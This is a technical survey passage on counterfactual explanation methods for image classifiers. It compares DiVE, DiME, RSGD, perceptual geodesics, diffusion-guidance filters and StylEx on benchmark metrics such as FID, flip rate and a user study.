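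Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, raise another objection. When they used Rodríguez and colleagues' code, they obtained the oracle by fine-tuning the VGGFace2 network on CelebA. Many CelebA attributes are correlated, so an oracle trained on its labels may pick up the same spurious cues as the classifier. If both associate lipstick with smiling, adding lipstick could make both predict "smiling". The benchmark would then count the counterfactual as trivial, even though it reveals a spurious cue.

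#### An oracle with the opposite role

To exclude adversarial examples, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, count a counterfactual as successful only if the oracle agrees with the classifier, the reverse of DiVE's rule. Their oracle is a second network that they train from scratch to imitate the classifier. Its weights are different, so a pattern that exploits the classifier's exact weights should not fool it. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar measure and counts only the most confident attempt for each original image, so several successes on one easy image cannot raise the score.

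Testing counterfactuals on both an imitation of the classifier and an independent oracle would be more informative than using either alone. A trivial counterfactual should change the predictions of both models, an adversarial example should change neither, and a counterfactual that relies on a spurious cue should change only the imitation's prediction, because the imitation has learned the same cue. DiVE's benchmark uses only the independent oracle, so it cannot distinguish counterfactuals that rely on spurious cues from adversarial examples.

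### The gender-bias test

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals reveal the gender bias they had planted in a smile classifier. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on data without this bias. After each search, an oracle with perfect accuracy on gender checked whether the person's apparent gender had changed.

Earlier work rated a method by how often gender changed for the biased classifier and how rarely it changed for the other one. Rodríguez and colleagues object that a classifier trained on biased data may not rely entirely on gender. They therefore estimated each classifier's actual bias from the difference between its accuracy on men and on women, and called this estimate the ground truth.

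| Classifier and requested decision | PE | xGEM+ | DiVE | Estimated ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, "smiling" | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased, "not smiling" | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased, "smiling" | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased, "not smiling" | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

DiVE comes closest to the estimate in two of the four cases, and xGEM+ and PE are each closest in one. All three methods change gender more often for the biased classifier, so they detect the bias. But their figures for that classifier are at most about half the estimate.

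The estimated bias and the share of counterfactuals that change gender are different quantities, so this gap does not necessarily mean that the methods miss half the bias. A classifier that recognises 95% of smiling men and 20% of smiling women has an estimated bias of 0.75. But a wider smile might still be enough to change its prediction for many faces, so it does not follow that 75% of its counterfactuals should change the person's gender. The estimate can be used to compare how biased two classifiers are, but not to work out what score a perfect explanation method would get.

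The test used DiVE without Fisher masks, so it does not show whether fixing the most influential factors would have hidden the bias. Jeanneret and colleagues also consider the test too extreme, because it makes two attributes perfectly correlated, whereas real data contain many partial correlations.

### Image quality and the number of steps

Rodríguez and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features. The FID summarises each set by the mean m and covariance matrix C of its features, and computes

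FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ ),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two identical sets have an FID of zero.

For smiles, DiVE had an FID of 29.4, compared with 35.8 for PE and 66.9 for xGEM+. For "Young", the FIDs were 33.8, 53.4 and 59.5 respectively. DiVE's FID for smiles rose to 55.9 when its decoder was trained on pixel-by-pixel error, so its advantage over PE depends on how the decoder was trained. These figures are also for DiVE without masks.

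The FID covers only counterfactuals that change the decision, and Rodríguez and colleagues did not report how many did. When Jeanneret and colleagues reran DiVE, only 44.6% of its searches succeeded for smiles, which conflicts with the original claim of more than 90% within 20 steps. They then allowed DiVE 100 steps and compared both versions with their own method, DiME, which uses a diffusion model to generate images by removing noise step by step. DiME adds some noise to the photograph and then removes it while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the requested decision.

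| | DiVE, original settings | DiVE, 100 steps | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed, smile | 44.6% | 92.0% | 97.6% |
| FID, smile | 29.4 | 36.8 | 3.17 |
| Same person recognised, smile | 97.3% | 73.4% | 98.3% |
| FID, "Young" | 33.8 | 39.9 | 4.15 |
| Same person recognised, "Young" | 98.2% | 52.2% | 95.3% |

The first column combines the new success rate with the quality scores from 2021. With 100 steps, DiVE changes most decisions, but a face-recognition network no longer recognises the person in about a quarter of the smile counterfactuals and almost half of those for "Young". The original scores may therefore mainly describe the faces that were easiest to change.

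The roughly tenfold difference in FID between DiVE and DiME comes mostly from their generators. DiVE's VAE blurs hair and background when it compresses the image. DiME starts from a partly noisy version of the photograph and keeps more of this detail. But it is slow because it runs the diffusion model about 1,800 times for one explanation.

Jeanneret and colleagues also question the use of the number of changed attributes as a score. A method that reveals every spurious correlation has to change many attributes, so it scores worse than one that only edits the smile. They propose the correlation difference,

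CD = Σₐ | c(q, a) − c′(q, a) |,

where q is the target attribute, c(q, a) is its correlation with attribute a in the data, and c′(q, a) is the correlation between their changes in the counterfactuals. A lower value means that attributes change together as they occur together in the data. DiME scores 2.30 and DiVE with 100 steps 2.36, so by this measure they are almost equal. However, the measure compares counterfactuals with the data rather than with the classifier. A generator that adds lipstick to every smile could score well even if the classifier ignores lipstick.

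### DiVE in later comparisons

Papers since 2022 have mostly copied DiVE's scores instead of rerunning the method. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) takes them from an earlier diffusion paper, and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) takes them from the original publications.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also copies the scores. For smiles, it lists an FID of 29.4 for DiVE and 0.71 for its own diffusion method. For age, the scores are 33.8 for DiVE and 0.77 for its own method. It has no success rate to list for DiVE.

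Copied results also mix different versions of the method. In Jeanneret and colleagues' table, the "DiVE" row for "Young" combines the FID of unmasked DiVE with the 4.58 changed attributes of clustered masks, and Guo and colleagues repeat this combination. Image resolution matters even more. On CelebA-HQ, a version of CelebA with larger and sharper photographs, *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) lists an FID of 107.5 for DiVE on age, and the same person is recognised in only 32.3% of cases. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) appears to compare its own CelebA-HQ results with DiVE's much better scores on the smaller images.

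The FID favours methods that leave most of the photograph unchanged. Researchers usually compare counterfactuals with the photographs they were made from, so every unchanged pixel lowers the distance. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) corrects for this by splitting the set of photographs in half, making counterfactuals from one half and comparing them with the other. With this correction, MaskDiME's FID for smiles rises from 0.71 to 3.29. DiVE's decoder redraws every pixel, so DiVE benefits little from the uncorrected measure.

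MaskDiME also uses masks, but for the opposite purpose: at each step, it confines changes to the area around the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5% for smiles). The changes gather around the mouth, and every smile decision in the test changed as requested. Such counterfactuals are trivial in Rodríguez and colleagues' sense. The usual scores do not penalise trivial counterfactuals, so DiVE's poor results in these tables are not evidence against fixing the most influential factors.

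Some recent comparisons leave out DiVE. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) compares its method with three diffusion methods, and *CounterFlow* (2026) is also compared only with newer methods.

### Has anyone replicated the Fisher mask?

Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiVE with clustered masks only to measure diversity. They generated several counterfactuals for each face and used LPIPS, a distance based on the features of a pretrained network, to measure how different they looked. The average distance was 0.044 for DiVE without masks, 0.086 for DiVE with clustered masks and 0.213 for DiME.

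Clustered masks nearly doubled the diversity, as expected when each search can change a different group of factors. This does not show that the counterfactuals were less trivial, because the measurement included searches that failed to change the decision. Guo and colleagues also point out that changes to an irrelevant background increase this kind of score.

The claim that Fisher masks produce more non-trivial counterfactuals has no known independent replication. A convincing replication would compare clustered masks with random masks that have the same group sizes. Clustering can produce one large group and several tiny ones, and a search that can change 100 factors is very different from one that can change four. Unless the sizes match, an experiment cannot separate the value of the Fisher matrix from the effect of the number of factors each search can change.

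## Reweighting the search direction instead of fixing factors

A hard mask multiplies each entry of the search gradient by zero or one. A factor just above the cut-off cannot move, while one just below it moves freely, even if the two influence the classifier almost equally. A softer constraint lets every factor move but assigns a penalty to each direction in latent space, so that the search moves less along heavily penalized directions. The penalties can come from the decoder, the classifier under examination or a third network, and this choice affects which changes the user sees.

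### Steepest descent under a metric

Ordinary gradient descent already contains a choice of distance. Among all latent steps δ of a given length, it takes the one that lowers the loss L most, and it measures length by δᵀδ. Suppose we measure squared length by δᵀMδ instead, where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. A small step changes the loss by ∇Lᵀδ. Minimising this while holding δᵀMδ fixed requires ∇L + 2κMδ = 0 for some multiplier κ > 0, so

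δ ∝ −M⁻¹∇L.

If M is diagonal, the reweighting divides each entry of the gradient by the penalty on that factor. A factor with a penalty of 100 moves a hundredth as far as it would with a penalty of 1. Off-diagonal entries can put a large penalty on changing several factors together, even when the penalty on changing each one alone is small.

The Fisher matrix F, itself a pullback metric, looks like the natural choice for M, but for a single image it has rank one and therefore no inverse. Adding the identity matrix makes it invertible without making it useful. With M = I + cF and F = p(1 − p)g gᵀ, where g is the logit gradient and c a positive weight,

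M⁻¹g = g / (1 + c·p(1 − p)‖g‖²).

The gradient of the classification loss is parallel to g, so this M shortens the step without changing its direction. To change the direction, M has to contain information beyond the gradient of the classifier's output at that point.

### A metric from the decoder's mean and uncertainty

*Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* takes this information from the decoder of a VAE. For each latent vector, the decoder outputs a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z) for every input variable, and a random output is

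x = μ(z) + σ(z) ∘ ξ,

where ξ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The Jacobian of x is J_μ + diag(ξ)J_σ. When we average its product with its own transpose over the noise, the cross terms vanish because ξ has mean 0, and the squared noise averages to 1. The result is the metric

M(z) = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ.

The first term penalizes directions that change the decoded output quickly. The second penalizes directions that change the decoder's uncertainty σ quickly, which is useful only if σ indicates where the data are. The method therefore computes σ with a separate network of bell-shaped functions in latent space, so that σ is small near the codes of the training data and grows away from them. Suppose two directions change the mean output equally, giving each a penalty of 1, but the second also leads out of the data and raises σ by 3 per unit. Its total penalty is then 1 + 3² = 10.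 Dividing each component of a loss gradient of (1, 1) by its penalty gives (1, 0.1), so the search stays mostly within the data.

The update, known as Riemannian stochastic gradient descent (RSGD), is

r = M(z)⁻¹∇L(z), z ← z − η r/‖r‖.

Dividing by the length of r gives every step the same latent length η, so the metric controls only the direction of each step. Where the metric weights all directions equally, the division cancels the weight, and RSGD moves exactly as far as an unweighted search with the same step length.

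RSGD also avoids a weakness of ranked factors, whose order depends on the units and rotation of the latent axes. If new coordinates u satisfy z = Au for an invertible matrix A, the gradient becomes Aᵀ∇L and the metric AᵀMA, so the reweighted gradient becomes A⁻¹r, which is the same movement as r in the old coordinates. With very small steps, the search therefore follows the same path through the data whichever axes the decoder uses, but its speed still depends on the axes because RSGD divides by ‖r‖.

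A toy experiment illustrates the effect of the uncertainty term. The data lay on a gently wavy sheet in three dimensions with a hole in the middle. Unweighted searches in the latent spaces of a VAE and of an invertible generator went straight across the hole. RSGD went around it, because the metric made distances longer in the region without data. A search could still cross the hole if no other route was shorter under the metric.

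### Adding the classifier's hidden layer

The decoder's metric takes no account of the classifier. A second version, RSGD-C, measures change in the classifier's last hidden layer. Many classifiers compute f(x) = sigmoid(wᵀh(x)), where h(x) is the list of features in that layer and w holds their weights. The squared length of a small change in the input is then the squared length of the resulting change in h, which gives the input metric J_hᵀJ_h. Pulling this back through the decoder gives

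M̂(z) = J_μᵀ(J_hᵀJ_h)J_μ + J_σᵀ(J_hᵀJ_h)J_σ.

The matrix A = J_hJ_μ measures how fast each hidden feature changes with each latent factor. Without the uncertainty term, M̂ is AᵀA, while the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)Aᵀw wᵀA. The Fisher matrix includes only changes along w, the one feature direction that affects the output, whereas M̂ includes every change in the hidden layer and can therefore have full rank.

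#### A two-factor example

Suppose a smile classifier has two hidden features, each with a weight of 1 in the logit. Increasing mouth width by one unit changes the first feature by 2, and increasing hair colour by one unit changes the second by 0.5. The logit gradient is then (2, 0.5) and M̂ is diag(4, 0.25), so the reweighted gradient is (0.5, 2). For a step of length 0.1, reweighting reduces the movement in mouth width from 0.097 to 0.024 and increases that in hair colour from 0.024 to 0.097. The table compares three ways to raise the logit by 2, assuming that the gradient and the metric stay constant.

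| Search | Change in mouth width | Change in hair colour | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted gradient | 0.94 | 0.24 | 10 |
| Reweighted by M̂⁻¹ | 0.50 | 2.00 | 21 |
| Mouth width fixed | 0 | 4.00 | 40 |

The reweighted search changes both hidden features equally. It moves them straight along w, which is the shortest route to the flat decision boundary in the hidden layer. The search needs about twice as many steps because most of each step changes a factor that has little effect per unit.

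The example suggests that the inverse metric acts as a soft mask: increasing the penalty on mouth width towards infinity would turn the second row into the third. This comparison is inferred from the algebra and does not appear in the RSGD paper. It is limited because RSGD-C penalizes a direction when hidden features change fast along it, whether or not those features carry the labelled attribute. Mouth width also still supplies half of the rise in the logit, so a user who sees a wider smile and different hair cannot tell from the image how much each contributed. A hard mask on a well-separated mouth factor would remove that doubt.

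### Results on tabular data

The experiments that compare RSGD with an unweighted search on real data used tabular data sets, so they are only indirect evidence about images. The first data set, Adult, contains about 49,000 census records with 13 variables, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The VAE had five latent factors. The researchers searched for counterfactuals for 7,859 people whom the classifier had correctly placed below the threshold.

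| Search | Steps | Distance to nearest training record | Total change from original | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 50 | 0.20 | 2.97 | 0.99 |
| Unweighted, with distance penalty | 50 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 0.99 |
| RSGD | 50 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| RSGD-C | 50 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Unweighted | 100 | 0.33 | 3.37 | 0.99 |
| RSGD | 100 | 0.06 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| RSGD-C | 100 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

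After 50 steps, RSGD's counterfactuals were five times closer to the training data than those of the unweighted search, but nearly a third of its searches had failed. The distances include only successful searches, so part of that advantage could come from leaving out the hardest cases. The results after 100 steps largely remove this concern, because RSGD then succeeded for 96% of people and still stayed closer to the data than the unweighted search had after 50 steps, with or without the penalty.

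A fixed number of steps also exaggerates the distances for the unweighted search, which crosses the decision boundary early and keeps going. The researchers therefore also compared the first counterfactual in each search that reached a given confidence. RSGD's counterfactuals were still closer to the data and to the original record, but took more steps to find.

The gain was smaller on the second data set, which covers credit. After 50 steps without a distance penalty, the average distance to the data was 0.024 for the unweighted search, 0.019 for RSGD and 0.015 for RSGD-C. The flip rates were 1.00, 0.89 and 0.81, respectively. At equal confidence, RSGD-C also moved further from the original record than RSGD did. The researchers suggest that RSGD-C's paths may be more realistic and easier to act on, but the measurements do not establish this. On Adult, RSGD and RSGD-C were nearly equal, so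 these tests give little reason to include the classifier in the metric.

Soft penalties did not protect variables that should have stayed fixed. The researchers marked age, sex and race as unchangeable, but after 50 steps on the Adult dataset, counterfactuals averaged 1.06 violations each with the unweighted search and 0.97 with RSGD. A user who needs a property to stay constant has to add a separate constraint.

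The metric is also difficult to apply to images because it needs reliable estimates of the decoder's uncertainty, and the researchers say that existing ways to obtain them work only in low-dimensional latent spaces. The Jacobians require more computation as the networks grow.

### Robust perceptual geodesics

In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) object that neither version of RSGD measures distance in a way that suits images. Pixel distance agrees poorly with human judgement. An ordinary classifier's features are sensitive to the faint patterns that make adversarial examples possible, so a metric built from those features can guide the search to an adversarial image on the data manifold.

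RSGD-C searches for the most direct change in the hidden features that crosses the boundary. In the two-factor example, if a faint change of shading moves those features the same way a smile does, both changes have the same length under the metric, so the metric does not favour the smile.

Zaher and colleagues therefore take the metric from a third network, an image classifier that other researchers had trained to withstand adversarial changes. The features of such robust networks tend to follow differences that people can see. If h_k(x) denotes the features in layer k and N_k their number, the image metric is

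G(x) = Σ_k (1/N_k) J_{h_k}ᵀJ_{h_k},

and the latent metric is JᵀG(D(z))J, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. Dividing by N_k prevents the largest layers from dominating.

#### Searching for a whole path

Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), adjusts a sequence of latent vectors z₀, …, z_T rather than a single one. A geodesic is a shortest path under a given metric, and PCG approximates one by minimising the energy

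E = (T/2) Σᵢ Σ_k (1/N_k) ‖h_k(D(zᵢ₊₁)) − h_k(D(zᵢ))‖².

Squaring the feature length of each step penalises abrupt changes as well as detours. For example, with one layer, N_k = 1 and T = 2, two steps of length 1 have an energy of 2, while steps of 0.5 and 1.5 cover the same total distance but have an energy of 2.5. The search has two phases.

1. Encode the photograph as z₀ and a real image of the target class as z_T, and place the other points on a straight line between them. Minimise E for 200 steps with both ends fixed.
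2. Release z_T and minimise E + λL for 300 steps, where L is the classification loss at the end point. Start with λ = 0.0001 and multiply it by 5 every 50 steps.

At the same intervals, PCG moves the end of the path back to whichever point already classified as the target class is closest to the original photograph, which pulls the counterfactual towards it. PCG then adds points until the path has as many as it started with. No step requires the inverse of the metric, because differentiating the energy already accounts for it.

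The result depends only moderately on the image chosen for z_T. Zaher and colleagues repeated the search 15 times per photograph with different target images. For cats turned into dogs, the average perceptual distance between the resulting counterfactuals was 21% of the distance between two random dog pictures.

#### Image experiments

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on images of animal faces, human faces and plant leaves, using StyleGAN generators (a family of GANs that produce detailed images). They compared it with REVISE, plain latent gradient descent, RSGD and RSGD-C. The table gives the results for animal faces. Robust FID and robust LPIPS use an adversarially robust feature network in place of the usual one. The semantic margin compares a counterfactual's average distance to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class with its average distance to the 16 nearest inside it.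 A positive margin means the counterfactual is closer to the target class.

| Method | FID | Robust FID | Robust LPIPS | Semantic margin | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 | 0.67 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Plain latent descent | 23.5 | 46.7 | 0.79 | −0.14 | 92% |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 94% |
| PCG | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 95% |

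The methods flip the classifier's decision at similar rates, so PCG's advantage is in the images it produces. REVISE changed the decision most often, but its images remained nearer to other classes than to the target, as expected of adversarial examples. REVISE also had the smallest Euclidean pixel distance on this data set (0.73, compared with 1.14 for PCG), which supports the objection to measuring proximity by pixel distance.

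The comparison is unfair to the original RSGD. StyleGAN has no σ(z), so Zaher and colleagues reimplemented RSGD without the uncertainty term, which keeps the search near the data. PCG also differs from the other methods in its metric, its search over a path and its start from a real image of the target class. That starting image alone could account for part of PCG's higher semantic margin.

Another test better isolates the effect of robust features, which help considerably even without a path or a new metric. Plain latent descent had a robust FID of 39.7 when it explained an ordinary classifier and 16.6 when it explained a robust one, while PCG reached 9.4 with an ordinary classifier. But explaining a robust classifier doesn't help a user who wants to understand an ordinary one.

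The exact size of PCG's lead is uncertain. The scores rely on robust features similar to those PCG optimises, although from a separate network. The paper also gives two semantic margins, 0.74 and 0.42, for what appears to be the same default setting on the same data. Even the lower one is far above RSGD-C's 0.05.

A high semantic margin is not always desirable in an explanation. If a smile classifier relies on hair colour, the most informative counterfactual changes the hair and leaves the mouth unchanged. The face would still resemble those of unsmiling people, so it could score below zero, like an adversarial example. Adding a broad grin would score well, although this change is trivial in the sense of Rodríguez and colleagues. PCG may also avoid faint patterns that the classifier uses, since the robust network has learned to ignore them.

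PCG is slow, but faster than RSGD, which has to solve a system of equations at every step. On one high-end graphics processor, an explanation took 3.4 minutes with PCG, 5.7 with RSGD, and 1.6 with plain latent descent.

### Filtering classifier gradients in diffusion models

Diffusion-based methods such as DiME add the classifier's gradient at each denoising step. Some methods compare this gradient with a direction supplied by the generator and remove the part that doesn't align with it, rather than measuring the length of the step.

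*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* introduces such a filter, called consensus guidance, for a method abbreviated to LDCE. Its reference comes from Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(c|x) = ∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x).

A diffusion model that can generate images with or without a requested class c estimates both terms on the right. Their difference acts as an implicit classifier and gives the direction in which the diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical of c. At every location in the latent image, LDCE computes the angle between this direction and the gradient of the classifier being explained. It keeps the classifier's gradient if the angle is below a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

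Suppose the reference direction at one location is (1, 0) and the threshold is 45 degrees. A classifier gradient of (1, 0.5) is 27 degrees from the reference, so the filter leaves it unchanged. A gradient of (0.5, 1) is 63 degrees away, so the filter sets it to zero. The filter is therefore still a hard mask, but it applies to locations instead of latent factors, and the method recomputes it at every step. The method uses the reference direction only to decide which gradients to keep and never adds it to the image.

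In a test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the filter made the counterfactuals more realistic but valid less often. For the class-label version, the FID fell from 21.7 to 14.0 and the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%. For the text-description version, the FID fell from 38.0 to 21.0 and the flip rate from 98.5% to 84.4%.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (LDCE) acknowledges that the filter can suppress the examined classifier's signal. This matters most for spurious cues. If a classifier associates snow with wolves and the diffusion model does not, the two directions may disagree wherever snow would appear, and the filter would hide the cue the user is looking for. The paper recommends running several searches with different random noise, because a feature suppressed in one may survive in another. Repeated searches help when the disagreement is accidental, but less when the diffusion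 model consistently fails to associate the cue with the class.

Some unintended cues pass the filter. On CelebA-HQ, the counterfactuals suggested that an age classifier used glasses as a sign of age. The researchers checked this with a separate image editor on 100 faces. Adding glasses to young people shifted the classifier's output by 7.6% towards "old", and removing them from older people shifted it by 8.7% towards "young". This was an easier case than the wolf and the snow, because the threshold was a loose 90 degrees and a general image model may itself associate glasses with age.

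The same researchers criticise an earlier diffusion method, DVCE, for producing counterfactuals that mostly explain the wrong model. DVCE aligns the classifier's gradient with that of an auxiliary robust classifier, and when they removed the original classifier and left only the robust one, the counterfactuals looked much the same. PCG uses its robust network only to measure distance, which should reduce this risk, but its images could still depend too little on the classifier because the starting image and the metric are independent of it. Running PCG on several classifiers with different known biases would test how much the images depend on the classifier being explained.

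### Reducing only the conflicting part

A gradient that points partly the wrong way can still contain useful information. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the gradient and weakens only the part that opposes the generator. The generator uses flow matching, in which a network predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which a noisy latent should move to become a clean one. CLEAR mixes 60% of the photograph's latent with 40% noise, then follows the flow back to a clean image in 20 steps.

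At each step, let u be the latent direction that most reduces the classification loss. CLEAR splits it into a part u∥ along v and a part u⊥ perpendicular to v. If u and v point in broadly the same direction, u stays unchanged. If they conflict, which means that the cosine of the angle between them is negative, CLEAR uses

û = u⊥ + (1 − β)u∥, with β = min(1, −cos(u, v)/τ).

The threshold τ is 0.5. For v = (1, 0) and u = (−0.3, 1), the cosine is −0.29 and β is 0.57, so û is (−0.13, 1). For u = (−1, 1), the conflict is strong enough to make β equal 1, and û is (0, 1). The method then limits the length of the guidance to that of v and adds it to the velocity.

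In matrix form, û = (I − βvvᵀ/‖v‖²)u. CLEAR thus reshapes the gradient as RSGD does, but it rescales only the component along v, by an amount that depends on the degree of conflict. With β = 1, it removes that component entirely, as a hard mask would.

Conflicts were common in all five tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested, and became more frequent towards the end of generation. Most must have been mild, since CLEAR kept 83% to 89% of the conflicting component on average. If every conflict had the same strength, the angle between u and v would be 93 to 95 degrees, just past perpendicular.

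The ablation on smiles compares this rule with the two extremes.

| Treatment of the conflicting part | FID | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 4.47 | 2.16 | 99.7% |
| Remove all of it | 3.66 | 1.63 | 95.6% |
| Weaken it in proportion to the conflict (CLEAR) | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% |

The proportional rule keeps the validity of full guidance and produces more realistic images than either extreme. However, Zeng and colleagues ran the quantitative ablation only on this task, and the result is sensitive to τ. With τ = 1, which halves the weakening of mild conflicts, the FID rose to 4.28, almost as high as with no weakening. Such a large effect from a modest change in guidance needs to be confirmed on other tasks.

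CLEAR also restricts where the image may change. It uses a heat map of the classifier's response to the target class to select the strongest 5% of pixels for smiles, 12% for age and 30% for ImageNet. It then keeps the largest connected region, enlarges it slightly and copies all pixels outside it from the photograph. This mask contributes at least as much to the results as the reweighting does, since the FID for smiles was 6.42 without CLEAR's restriction on latent changes.

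On CelebA-HQ, CLEAR had an FID of 2.18 for smiles, compared with 2.51 for MaskDiME and 13.6 for the text version of LDCE. It also ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. When the FID was corrected for unchanged pixels, CLEAR's lead over MaskDiME was proportionally smaller, with scores of 17.4 and 18.1. For age, CLEAR's FID was 4.11, and every decision changed as requested.

ImageNet was harder for CLEAR, whose FID for changes between horses and zebras was 24.3. This was better than the 84.2 of LDCE with class labels but worse than the 8.0 of RCSB, a diffusion method that works directly on pixels. CLEAR changed the classifier's decision in 99.9% of cases and RCSB in 94.7%.

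CLEAR's reference direction has one advantage over LDCE's for finding spurious cues. The flow runs without a class label, so it points the latent toward a cleaner image rather than a more typical wolf, and a change that adds realistic snow need not conflict with it. The spatial mask could still exclude the snow, because it keeps only one connected region. If the classifier responds most strongly to the animal's head, the background stays unchanged.

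## Ranking directions by edits that change the decision

A gradient predicts how a small change in a latent factor would affect the classifier's output. A more direct test is to make a change of realistic size by moving the latent vector along one direction, decoding it, and checking whether the classifier's decision changes on the new image. The user repeats this over many images and ranks the directions by how many decisions each one changes. Denton and colleagues counted changed decisions this way for labelled attributes. Later methods test hundreds or thousands of unnamed directions.

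Edits that change the decision reveal effects that a gradient misses. For example, tinted glasses might affect the decision only once the lenses hide the eyes. Ranking directions by these edits also requires only the classifier's outputs, so it works on a classifier that the user can query but not differentiate.

Counting flips leaves out an edit that raises f from 0.10 to 0.49 but includes one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51, so the ranking depends partly on how many images lie near the decision boundary. Testing one edit at a time also misses factors that can replace each other, as in the example of a painting that sells if it has either beauty or historical value.

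The main drawback is the amount of computation. One backward pass per image gives the gradient for every factor, but testing 128 factors in both directions on 1,000 images requires decoding 256,000 images. At 14 images per second, that takes about five hours.

### StylEx and its search for influential coordinates

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman et al., 2021) introduced StylEx, an early system of this kind. StylEx uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts its latent vector into many style coordinates, which control the generator's layers. Earlier research had found that a single style coordinate often controls a single visible attribute.

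When Lang and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on retinal photographs without the classifier, it produced only healthy-looking retinas, so no edit could add a sign of disease. StylEx therefore trains the generator, its discriminator and an encoder E with the classifier C in the loop. The generator receives both E(x) and C(x), and its reconstruction of the photograph x is x′. The total loss is

L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) ).

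L_adv rewards realistic images, and L_reg is StyleGAN2's usual regularisation. L_rec keeps x′ close to x in pixel values, perceptual distance and latent code. The last term penalises a reconstruction that the classifier scores differently from the photograph. If the classifier gives the photograph a probability of 0.9 and the reconstruction 0.5, the penalty is 0.51.

After training, a procedure called AttFind looks for the style coordinates with the largest effect on the output for a class y:

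1. Collect images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. For each image, raise and lower every style coordinate in turn, decode the result and record the change in the logit for y.
3. Average the changes over the images, and ignore any coordinate whose average effect is positive in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove the images in which this edit raised the logit by more than a threshold t, and repeat with the rest until no images remain or the list is long enough.

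Removing images helps AttFind detect cues that matter in only a minority of them. Suppose there are 20 unsmiling faces and t is 2. Widening the mouth raises the "smiling" logit by 4 in 17 faces and has no effect in the other three. Lightening the hair raises it by 1 in every face, and removing glasses raises it by 5 in only the other three. Over all 20 faces, the average effects are 3.4 for the mouth, 1 for hair and 0.75 for glasses, so ranking by average would put glasses last. AttFind selects the mouth first and removes the 17 faces it affects. Among the remaining three, glasses have an average effect of 5, so they come second.

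The same step can make AttFind miss a cue. If glasses mattered in three of the 17 faces instead, AttFind would remove those faces before it could select glasses. AttFind finds a spurious cue most easily in images where the legitimate attribute has little effect.

To explain one image, StylEx can rank the selected coordinates by their effect on that image alone. For one face, the five attributes that most influenced an age classifier differed from those with the largest average effect. StylEx can also combine edits, adding the most effective remaining one at each step until the decision changes. Changing the decision for one diseased leaf took three edits, each with only a small effect on its own.

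#### The user study

Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attributes that StylEx found. Participants saw four animations, each showing the effect of changing one attribute. The two on the left showed the same attribute, and participants had to choose which of the two on the right also showed it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The study compared StylEx with an earlier method by Wu and others, which ranks the coordinates of a standard StyleGAN by how much their values differ between classes. Participants recognised StylEx's top six attributes in 96% of cases for a gender classifier, compared with 78% for the earlier method. The respective figures were 98% and 85% for age, 93% and 65% for cats and dogs, and 92% and 91% for plants.

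In a second test, other participants described each change in one to four words. For every StylEx coordinate except one, all the descriptions shared a word. Everyone used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. With the earlier method, the descriptions shared a word for fewer than half the coordinates.

These results are good evidence that people can name the attributes, but not that the explanations help people predict the classifier's decisions or notice its mistakes, because the tasks tested neither.

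#### How often the edits change the decision

Lang and colleagues also measured how often edits to the top ten attributes could change the decision, using 1,000 random images for each classifier.

| Classifier | Standard GAN, ranked by class difference | Standard GAN, ranked by AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
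| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The first two columns use the same kind of generator and differ only in the ranking. For faces, the top ten attributes ranked by intervention were more than five times as likely to change the decision as the top ten ranked by class differences. Much of this advantage is expected, because AttFind selects coordinates for their effect on the classifier. The comparison does not show whether AttFind would beat a ranking by gradients.

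Training with the classifier had a large effect for retinas but almost none for faces. Lang and colleagues identify the top two retinal attributes as exudates and cotton wool, which doctors recognise as signs of disease. The flip rate alone is not enough to distinguish such signs from faint adversarial patterns.

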